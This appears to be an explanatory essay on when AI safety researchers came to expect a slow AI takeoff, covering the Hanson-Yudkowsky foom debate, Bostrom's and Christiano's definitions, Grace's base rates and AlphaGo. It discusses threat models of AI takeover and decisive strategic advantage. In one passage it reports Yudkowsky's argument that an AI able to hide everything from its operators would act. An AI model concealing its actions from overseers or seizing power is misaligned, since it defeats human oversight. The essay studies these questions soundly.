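# Did AI safety researchers come to expect a slow takeoff before or after the scaling-law evidence?

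## What is being asked, and what do "slow" and "fast" takeoff mean?

AI safety researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff". It usually starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have long argued about how long takeoff would last and how much warning would come before it, because the answer affects almost everything they might recommend. If AI went from modest effects to overwhelming power within a week, its builders would have one attempt at making it safe and governments would have no time to regulate it. If weaker AI spent several years transforming the world first, people could learn from its failures and pass laws.

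Around 2014, many AI safety researchers expected takeoff to take closer to a week. By about 2021, many expected it to take years, with progress that was steep by any historical standard but had no sudden jump. One explanation is that new evidence changed their minds. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's loss (its prediction error) from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Later that year, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Researchers who saw error fall smoothly as models grew might well have stopped expecting a jump.

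We can test this explanation by checking dates. Someone who already expected a slow takeoff in 2018 did not get the idea from a 2020 paper, though the paper may have made them more confident. Dates are weaker evidence in the other direction, since someone who changed their mind in 2021 may have done so for reasons unrelated to language models.

### Whose beliefs

The AI safety community has no membership roll. The people whose views are at issue mostly worked at, or argued with, a handful of bodies:

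- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and where the expectation of a sudden takeoff was strongest.
- The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024.
- Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that paid for much of the field's work and employed its own researchers to forecast AI.
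- AI Impacts, a small research project under Katja Grace that collects historical evidence bearing on the future of AI.
- The safety teams at AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind and later Anthropic. Paul Christiano, whose definition of "slow" most people now use, worked at OpenAI when he wrote it.
- The forums they shared, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the argument took place in public.

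People moved between these groups and more joined every year, so the average opinion on a forum can change even if nobody there changes their mind.

### Bostrom's scale and Christiano's test

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its first widely used scale for takeoff speed. It measures the time a machine takes to go from roughly human level to far exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Matthew Barnett explains in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a survey of the competing usages, that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let developers test each somewhat stronger system before building the next. In a fast takeoff, what happens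 inside a single project could determine the outcome.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), a blog essay, defines slow and fast takeoff by the order of two events rather than by elapsed time. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output is the total value of what the world produces in a year. Christiano adds that in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year before any four-year doubling has been completed. Barnett notes that this leaves out people who think output will never double in a year, a position he calls "no takeoff".

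Output that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3%, roughly the world's recent growth rate, that takes about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. The fastest doubling of world output since the year 0 took 15 years and ended in 1975, according to Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*. His "slow" takeoff therefore requires the world economy to grow nearly four times as fast as it did then. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, set a similar threshold for "transformative AI", according to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Her threshold was growth of 20 to 30% a year, which doubles output in about two and a half to four years.

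A takeoff can be slow by this definition and still happen within a few years. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and the rate doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and then 192%. The four years from 6% to 48% multiply output by about 2.2, so a four-year doubling is complete before any one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff is slow. Yet growth takes only six years to go from 3% to a rate that nearly triples output in a year. If growth instead goes from 3% to 30% for one year and then to 300%, the takeoff is fast despite the year at 30%, because three years at 3% and one at 30% multiply output by only about 1.4.

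Six years falls in the middle of Bostrom's "moderate" range and well short of his "slow", which begins at decades. Christiano expected years, not months, between AI that could push growth to 50% a year and AI that could push it to 100%, a gap Bostrom would also have called moderate.

Bostrom and Christiano were timing different things. Bostrom measured from the point when AI reaches human level, while much of Christiano's four-year doubling would happen before then, driven by weaker systems. Christiano disagreed with people who expected a fast takeoff about what the world would look like just before powerful AI arrived. If AI drove several years of extraordinary growth and then went from human level to superintelligence over a weekend, the takeoff could count as slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's.

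Other writers drew the lines elsewhere. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both of the Future of Humanity Institute, used a scale with two categories in place of Bostrom's three: for Cotton-Barratt and Ord a fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days and a slow one years or decades. The wiki entry LessWrong's *AI takeoff* stretches "hard" takeoff, the older name for the fast kind, to cover months as well. A current textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, which is Bostrom's "moderate" under a new name. The same five-year transition would get a different label depending on whom one asked:

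| Whose usage | What the label depends on | "Slow" | A five-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human level to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Time from near human level to far beyond it | Years or decades | Slow |
| Christiano | Order of doublings in world output | Four-year doubling first | Either, depending on when growth rises |
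| CeSIA | How gradually capabilities improve | Months or years | Slow |

Some of the apparent change in belief may be a change in terminology. A researcher who in 2015 expected the transition to take three years would have called that a moderate takeoff. By 2019, the same researcher could have called it a slow takeoff and appeared to have changed their mind. Any statement about takeoff therefore has to be read using its author's definition at the time, which quite often was not given. AI Impacts presents both Bostrom's scale and Christiano's test, and notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

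### Speed and continuity

After 2018, "slow takeoff" mostly meant the view that weaker AI transforms the world first, so that powerful AI arrives in a world already changing fast. "Fast takeoff" meant the view that AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming power with little in between. Neither term is really about duration. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that he had long taken "slow" to mean a takeoff that lasts longer, and he thought people on the forum had wasted a lot of time arguing past one another because of the term. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp". He also suspected that a smooth takeoff would tend to finish sooner, because AI that is useful early can help build the next AI, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody uses it that way until near the end.

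A "smooth" takeoff is a continuous one. Grace defined the opposite, a discontinuity, fairly exactly as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have brought the same gain. If a machine's score on some test has risen by 10 points a year and one new design adds 100 points at once, that design is a ten-year discontinuity. Conversely, Barnett called a takeoff continuous if the development of powerful AI stays roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress.

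Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be extremely fast. A quantity that has doubled every month for years, and keeps doing so, grows about four-thousandfold in a year without any discontinuity. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy modelled AI takeoff as a smooth increase in "effective compute", the computation behind the largest AI systems adjusted for better algorithms, with no sudden insights. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all the tasks people do would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. The model's median time for crossing that gap was three years.

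Some preferred "gradual" or "incremental" to Barnett's "continuous", because a continuous curve can still be nearly vertical. Barnett himself raised a deeper difficulty, which is that whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on which past trend one extrapolates. Someone extrapolating from the growth of the 1700s would have failed to predict the industrial revolution, so by this definition the nineteenth century broke the trend, yet few people would call it sudden.

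A single scale from slow to fast describes the actual positions poorly. Robin Hanson, an economist and the best-known early critic of sudden takeoff, thought it unlikely that one AI project would outpace the rest of the world, but he also thought that machine intelligence might cause the economy to double within months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the gains would be concentrated in one place, and Barnett warns against describing Hanson as someone who expected slow growth.

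Even if the technology improves continuously, its effects may not be continuous. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world increases. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky drew the same distinction from the other side of the debate, in comments on Christiano's essay. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction, there was a reactor that had almost reached it, and this gave the world no useful warning. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to sit still, while one that can hide everything can act, so a small gain in the ability to deceive could produce a very large change in behaviour. On this view, a historian could always find some quantity that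 rose smoothly, but the people living through the event would still have experienced a jump.

### Output as a measure

The main objection to Christiano's test is that AI could become dangerous before it shows up in the growth figures. In Yudkowsky's extreme version, growth would stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He argued that law, bureaucracy and habit hold the economy to its trend. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was administrative, so a smarter designer would change little. An AI that built its own factories would not face these constraints.

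In a less extreme historical precedent, the balance of power shifted long before growth became rapid. By 1700 European states ruled much of the Americas and controlled the main ocean routes, and for many of the peoples who had lost power the outcome was already irreversible. Yet on the figures in *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling of world output then in progress took about 200 years and ended only in 1765.

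Christiano chose output as his measure because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. That is reasonable if the effects arrive together, but the two sides disagree partly about whether they would.

The test is also weak because its result can depend on the exact growth rate of AI output. As a crude model, suppose that AI output simply adds to human output, that human output grows at 3% a year, and that AI output multiplies by a constant factor every year. If the factor is three, total output barely completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If the factor is four, it doesn't, so the takeoff is fast, even though both curves are smooth. Near that boundary, the label depends on a growth rate that nobody in 2018 could have known, so two researchers could have agreed about almost everything and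 still expected different kinds of takeoff by Christiano's definition.

The weakness matters less for establishing who believed what, and when, than it would for a forecast. The test still sorts opinions reasonably well, because the people who thought in 2018 that AI would be transforming the economy before it became overwhelming knew that they disagreed with Yudkowsky. But it complicates the idea that they followed the evidence, because nobody has ever changed their mind about takeoff by watching what Christiano's definition measures. World output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one. Whatever changed people's minds between 2014 and 2021 must have been indirect, whether an argument, a historical comparison, or a trend in some quantity other than output.

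### Three possible answers

Researchers may have come to expect a slow takeoff after seeing the scaling-law evidence. If so, the field's written statements should mostly favor a sudden takeoff until 2020 and a slow one afterwards, and people who changed their minds should mention scaling laws or GPT-3 when they explain why.

Alternatively, researchers may have come to expect a slow takeoff before the scaling-law evidence appeared. In that case, the slow view should already have been common in 2018 and 2019, with its own arguments, and the 2020 results could only have strengthened an opinion that many researchers already held.

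Alternatively, researchers may have come to expect a slow takeoff at different times and for different reasons. An essay may have persuaded some and a graph others, while some already held the view when they joined the community. The average view would then have shifted without a single cause, and the date of that shift would do little to explain why any particular researcher expected a slow takeoff.

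## What had been written about takeoff before 2018?

To tell when researchers changed their minds, we need to know what they believed beforehand, and what they wrote at the time is a safer guide than memory. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay based on a rereading of the best-known debate about takeoff, found that the "recollected mythology" of the two positions differed somewhat from what Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued.

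### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog they then shared about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, an outcome they called "foom". MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). According to LessWrong's page on the debate, the two argued again in person in June 2011, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014.

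Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses them to build better tools, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, and he pointed out that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

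Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals hypertext, email and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without becoming radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, no single project can get far ahead of the community it depends on.

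Yudkowsky saw no reason to extend past growth rates to an AI that could rewrite its own code, because such an AI would redesign itself. At each earlier stage in this history, whatever did the designing had stayed almost fixed. Cats didn't redesign the natural selection that produced them, and after human brains produced science and industry, scientists still think with much the same brain as the first farmers.

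*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky 2008), the central essay on his side, expressed this in two equations. If a designer of fixed ability adds m units of improvement a year, the total after t years is y = mt, a straight line. If the improvements go back into the designer, the rate of improvement is proportional to the total so far, so dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Human technology already improves roughly exponentially, although human brains stay the same. Yudkowsky wrote that with ever-better computers doing the research, "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential".

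Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out or to run away. A climb at a pace convenient for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow possibility he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". He compared the process to a pile of uranium, in which adding material can turn a dying chain reaction into a growing one. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to ten, and progress stops there. If each leads to 1.1 more, the total grows without limit.

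The comparison shows why there might be a threshold, but little about how fast a takeoff would be. At 1.1, the number of new improvements doubles about every seven rounds, which is a week if a round takes a day and seven years if a round takes a year. A commenter on the essay similarly complained that m can take any value, so nothing in the equation separates fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months when he also said that no mathematics could predict its course. He answered that one can estimate how small a target is without computing the trajectory, as with an asteroid that must pass through a small region of space to hit Earth. That is a fair reply only if human timescales are a small part of the range of plausible speeds, which his critics doubted.

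Yudkowsky also had reasons for expecting a jump that didn't depend on self-improvement. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees yet are vastly more capable, which to him "lightly" suggested that general intelligence has a threshold past which a small change brings a large gain in ability. He also believed that hardware had advanced further than the theory of how to use it. A processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so an AI built on the right theory might think at computer speed from the start. And an AI that was improving slowly could take over or rent thousands of times more hardware within minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. Much of this reasoning assumes that researchers had computing power to spare but were short of ideas, so evidence about how performance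 depends on computing power could strengthen or weaken it.

He expected the main discontinuity to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. One reader replied that this could give people years or decades of warning, because until then humans would be adding skills to the AI one by one. This is essentially the view later called slow takeoff, though it appeared only in a blog comment.

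Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was setting a new, untested theory against ideas about innovation that social scientists had long tested. He also listed what widens or narrows one competitor's lead over the rest. A design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it, while information leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers narrow it. He thought farming and industry had spread fairly evenly mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this partly explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

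Hanson expected the economy to grow very fast, doubling once a month, but Yudkowsky objected that this was too slow because a self-improving AI need not be limited to that pace.

### Models of speed, 2013 and 2014

Yudkowsky tried to strengthen his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that MIRI included in the book of the debate. He asked how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. He treated human evolution as evidence that the return is high, since natural selection doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further gain in our ancestors' intelligence. Much of the report proposes research in which people would write down competing curves for the return and discard those that are inconsistent with history. He still leaned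 towards an explosion, but said that nobody had yet measured the return, which would settle the matter.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought a similar model to a much larger readership. In it, a machine's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). People supply most of the effort until a point Bostrom called the crossover. After that, the machine supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the machine's intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, and if the difficulty falls, it grows faster than that. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later essay that reproduces Bostrom's diagram, points out that the curve is fairly steady up to human level and changes pace abruptly at that point and again at the crossover. In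 this picture, AI below human level does little to speed up its own development.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he didn't rule out a slow one. A moderate takeoff on his scale can last years, so a reader who accepted his argument in 2014 could already expect a takeoff of that length. Bostrom was less committed to a takeoff of days than the book's reputation suggests.

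Takeoff speed mattered to Bostrom largely because it affects whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. He found that in past technological races the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. At that distance, the leader would finish a takeoff lasting days before the runner-up started, while several projects would go through a takeoff lasting decades side by side. A moderate takeoff could have either result, because the same head start gives a larger advantage when capability grows faster. If capability doubles every month, a project six months ahead is 64 times as capable as its rival, but if it doubles every two years, the project is only about 19% more capable. Even the 64-fold lead lasts only if rivals cannot copy the leader's methods or catch up by trading with it.

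### Who already doubted a sudden jump?

Copying and trade were central to Hanson's case against a hard takeoff when Open Philanthropy interviewed him. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) describes a "hard takeoff" as one in which a single AI improves extremely quickly, for instance within weeks or days, and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson thought this very unlikely, mainly because he believed that the human brain has many modules with different structures. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. For example, if a task passes through a hundred equally slow modules, doubling the speed of one shortens the task by half a per cent.

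He added that growth models with strong positive feedback rarely produce explosions in practice, and that an AI that needed to trade with anyone would probably lose its chance of a monopoly. Early humans had gained a decisive advantage over other species, but most later innovators had not, because others could copy them or trade with them. His example was Europe, which innovated faster than other regions during the Industrial Revolution. He argued that Europe needed goods from those regions and so spread its methods. European states also conquered much of the world, which weakens the example.

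According to the notes, Open Philanthropy itself saw "some possibility" that "a few more key advances", each about as significant as the recent progress in deep learning, might solve most of the remaining problems in building AI that matches human intelligence in crucial ways. It thought it more plausible that a few insights would let an AI quickly learn how to improve than that they would directly improve its performance. Open Philanthropy was therefore agnostic, with some sympathy for the view that takeoff would be sudden.

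Open Philanthropy's other statements from 2016 dealt with different questions. In May, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Neither the definition nor the forecast covers how abrupt the change would be. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, examined whether earlier waves of optimism about AI should make forecasters more cautious, a question about when AI will arrive. Hanson meanwhile applied to Open Philanthropy for funding to study a world in which many AI developers share power. According to George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he called the project "AI As Software".

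AI safety researchers were treating slow takeoff as a serious possibility by 2014. That year, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord compared what fast and slow takeoffs would mean for people trying to reduce the risk. Paul Christiano wrote in a blog post the same year, *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, that he expected human-level AI to greatly accelerate economic growth, human wages to fall, and human values to stop being the only thing shaping the future. Much like Hanson, he described AI as affecting the whole economy, and he did not discuss a single machine escaping its makers. But his prediction of much faster growth is compatible with either kind of takeoff, because it doesn't specify what the world would look like just before growth accelerates.

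In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Christiano argued that people might build AGI by scaling up and refining known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that safety researchers should prepare for that case. The essay is about which systems to study and does not forecast takeoff speed. But it removes one reason for expecting a jump, since an AGI built from familiar parts would not depend on one team finding a missing theory. Someone who took the essay seriously in 2016 had a reason to expect continuity more than three years before OpenAI published its scaling laws.

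Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, published his reservations about MIRI's research in 2017. MIRI was trying to understand mathematically how an ideal reasoner should work. Dewey doubted that the results would apply to advanced systems built with machine learning, noted that few AI researchers supported the programme, and thought other approaches, including Christiano's, were more promising. His doubts concerned MIRI's methods, and someone could share all of them and still expect takeoff to last a week, so they don't by themselves show that opinion was moving away from MIRI in general.

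### How people read AlphaGo

The first big test case was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui and in March 2016 defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Miles Brundage wrote on the eve of the March match, quoted the president of the British Go Association, who called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". In *AlphaGo*, a LessWrong thread on the Fan Hui match, commenters differed about how far the result extended beyond Go. One called AlphaGo's combination of deep learning and tree search a practical approximation of universal intelligence, while another noted that machines had matched human vision only in very specific tasks.

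Yudkowsky (2016) thought that AlphaGo's wins supported his view. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, he argued that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else, without buying components from rival makers of Go programs and without much of the detailed work those rivals had accumulated. DeepMind had used similar technology to learn dozens of Atari games without adjusting it for each one. He also argued that AI passes through human level quickly, joking that AlphaGo had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January".

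Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky wrote in an added note that the loss partly invalidated what he had written, and that the period in which a machine is superhuman in some ways but still beatable might be longer than he had thought. The concession was small, but the length of that period matters for takeoff because a long one gives people time to learn how a system fails.

Hanson (2016), in *How Different AGI Software*, answered that Go was the wrong kind of case. A single firm can often make a large leap in one product, but a nation's economy combines so many products that no single innovation moves it much. An AGI would need abilities as broad as a nation's, whereas a Go program is as narrow as an ordinary product. Hanson thought a local foom was possible but that the idea received too much attention, and he asked its supporters to assemble a dataset of software innovations and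 show that AI advances were unusually large and general. AI Impacts had already begun collecting historical cases of sudden progress, but across all kinds of technology.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, sharpened the disagreement. Meyer (2017), in *Google’s New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone*, reported that it had thoroughly beaten the version that stopped playing humans in May. It learned without any human games and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called this "an element of evidence" for his side. Hanson had held that accumulated knowledge matters more than a system's basic design, but DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and obtained a stronger player. The machine also hadn't redesigned itself, so in Yudkowsky's view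 self-improvement wasn't even necessary to get "things that look like FOOM". He acknowledged that Go is a closed game and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, which he explained by saying that reality had turned out more extreme than he was. That is possible, but AlphaGo's progress is weaker evidence for his theory because he bet against it.

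Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that programmers solve most real problems by combining many such tools, and that managing the complexity of these combinations becomes the main difficulty. One capable system that relies mainly on a single tool is therefore little evidence of whether AGI could do so. He thought the best evidence would be the actual complexity of the strongest broad systems. He also noted that, averaged over all fields, AI had progressed so slowly that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. MIRI (2017) reported the exchange in its November newsletter and listed Christiano's comments on AlphaGo Zero beside it. Christiano was mostly interested in the training method, which resembled one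 he had proposed for keeping AI systems safe.

By the end of 2017 Yudkowsky had also changed what he emphasised. In a reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, he wrote that he would now speak of "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further improvement, and that self-improvement was only one input to it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the passage. Later evidence from scaling bears much more directly on a theory about how power grows with resources than on a theory about machines rewriting their own code.

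### Positions in print by the end of 2017

Every position in the later argument had at least a partial defender more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. Yudkowsky expected a sudden and concentrated takeoff. Bostrom leaned towards a fast or moderate one and treated slow takeoff as possible. Open Philanthropy took the sudden scenario seriously without committing to it. Hanson had argued against the sudden scenario since 2008, but as an outside critic, and mainly because he expected the gains to be spread widely. Christiano had published an economic picture of AI's impact and an argument that AGI might need no new insight, but he did not publish his definition of slow takeoff until 2018. These documents show that the slow view was available by 2017, but not how many people held it or any of the other views.

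When Hanson posted his reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, one reader who found Hanson more convincing said he would move "somewhat strongly" towards Yudkowsky if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. A scaling law for language models comes close to showing this, since the same simple design improves as it grows. By that reader's standard, the evidence that supposedly persuaded researchers to expect a slow takeoff should have moved them towards expecting a fast one.

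## What did the 2018 arguments for a slow takeoff rest on?

On 24 February 2018, Paul Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog, and Katja Grace published a collection of arguments about sudden progress on the AI Impacts website. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that Christiano had "basically the same idea at the same time". She found the debate disappointing because hardly anyone had changed their mind and much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. So she wrote down the reasons she had heard for expecting a jump near AGI and asked readers to send any she had missed.

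Neither Grace nor Christiano claimed to have settled the matter. Grace didn't yet find any of the arguments on her list very compelling, but she supposed she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability. Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, his LessWrong note introducing his essay, that lots of people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him and that he didn't feel he really understood their view.

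### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano built his main argument in three steps:

1. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI, and it is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to work out how to do the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one.
2. The slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
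3. So the transformation begins before AGI arrives.

A "worse" AI can be slower, more expensive, less reliable or less general, and developers can choose which of these faults to accept. Suppose a future AGI could do an engineer's job for $10 an hour. Before anyone can build it, someone can probably build a system that does the job for $100 an hour, or one that does most of the job and needs a person to finish. By the time the $10 version goes on sale, the earlier versions have already changed the market. Christiano agreed with a reader's restatement that developers gradually improve the whole range of possible trade-offs between price, speed and ability, so the best available AI seldom leaps ahead.

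The first step relies on economic reasoning about competition and on the history of technology, in which worse versions usually come before good ones. Christiano thought nuclear weapons were probably the best counterexample, but they depended on unusual physics. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He spends most of his essay arguing that AI has no comparable gap.

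Yudkowsky replied at length in September 2021, in a live commentary that precedes the conversation in Yudkowsky and Christiano, and called the second step a "massively invalid reasoning step". He argued that an AI might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one without having 95% of its ability. AlphaGo, he said, added little to earlier techniques, yet its play broke the trend. AlphaFold, DeepMind's first program for predicting the shapes of proteins, wasn't good enough to start replacing other methods, but AlphaFold 2 was. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

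These examples show that nearly the same ideas can produce very different results, but Christiano was writing about nearly the same performance. An AI that performs far worse because it lacks one insight isn't a slightly worse AGI in his sense. This defence makes the second step of his argument easier to defend, but it makes the argument depend more on the first step, which now requires that developers can always build something just short of any given level of performance. Yudkowsky denied that. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect a slow takeoff if AI resembles most technologies, and both sides still had to argue about whether it does.

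Christiano also inferred that very powerful AI would emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and people were probably alarmed. Yudkowsky accepted that people might be alarmed by then but doubted that they would respond sensibly. He pointed to Covid, when rich countries that had obtained most of their vaccines didn't scramble to build more factories. His objection doesn't contradict Christiano's forecast, but it weakens the hope that a slow takeoff would make the world safer by giving governments a warning.

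### Grace's base rate

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the AI Impacts page that holds her collection, Grace first asked how often technologies jump in general and then, separately, whether AGI is different enough to jump more often.

Her answer to the question about technology in general was "very rarely". In an unfinished survey, she had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. She didn't count the first appearance of something, because the first scooter of any brand raises the number of such scooters from zero, which is an infinite but uninteresting jump.

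She then went through eleven arguments that AGI is special. She gave a counterargument and a verdict for each, and for most she listed findings that would change her mind. For example, she would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if a quantitative model of the feedback predicted very fast growth. She found the arguments uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

Several of the eleven arguments work only if a jump has already happened for some other reason. One is that software is cheap to copy, so the first AGI could become millions of AGIs almost at once. Grace answered that a good new audio player can also be copied onto many computers, but on each it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so people adopt it gradually. Copying can amplify a jump, but she couldn't see how it would cause one.

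Christiano gave a similar answer to people who pointed out that a machine-learning system can go from useless to excellent within days of training. He argued that the finished system should be compared with the one somebody could have trained six months earlier. If it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half as much six months before to train one that could transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

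Grace also considered whether AGI might "start high" on some trait, as the first aeroplane did with its 40-foot wingspan. She replied that no one cares much about wingspan. She argued that if AGI suddenly brought a trait that could transform the economy, some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would have to jump too.

In quick comments on Grace's page in 2018, Yudkowsky said that it raised the level of the debate "by a lot" but that many of its steps needed spelling out. He couldn't tell which of her arguments used past progress as evidence about how results depend on effort. Others seemed to him only to class AGI with other technologies and put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. Her base rate does depend on classing AGI that way. She presented it as a starting point for someone who knows nothing particular about AGI, and it is a reasonable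 one, but a count of past jumps cannot show that AGI belongs in that class. Neither of them resolved the point in 2018.

In 2019 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, said that its researchers had not had time to write a thorough response and that people should not take their silence as agreement. The best-known defenders of fast takeoff answered the two 2018 pieces only with short comments until Yudkowsky's commentary three and a half years later.

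### Humans and chimpanzees

Of the arguments for a fast takeoff that Christiano discussed, he treated only the comparison with chimpanzees as real evidence. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is organized in much the same way, yet only humans do science. If AI is similar, tripling a weak system's computing power and adjusting it slightly could take it from nearly useless to overwhelmingly powerful.

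Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because natural selection never favoured usefulness. Skill at designing machines or passing on discoveries did little for a chimpanzee's chances of reproducing. Simple changes may therefore have been available that would have made apes much better at technology, but they spread only when conditions shifted. Technological ability then rose suddenly even though selection was changing the species gradually. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, so he expected it to improve smoothly. AI Impacts gave the same reply and concluded that developers could probably make an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. Grace also doubted that individual intelligence explains human success, since language let people share what they learned.

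Christiano also put a limit on how far the comparison between apes and humans should change anyone's mind. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose that progress in intelligence is naturally continuous when someone is aiming at it. Let s be the probability, judged before looking at any apes, that natural selection neglected technological ability and then happened to produce a lot of it. The leap from apes to humans then has a probability of at least s. If intelligence naturally comes in jumps, the leap has a probability of at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of jumps can't exceed 1/s. Someone who began at even odds should therefore move to at most two to one in favour of jumps if s is one half, and at most ten to one if s is one tenth. The limit depends on one's estimate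 of s, which Christiano didn't state and which is hard to make without already knowing the outcome.

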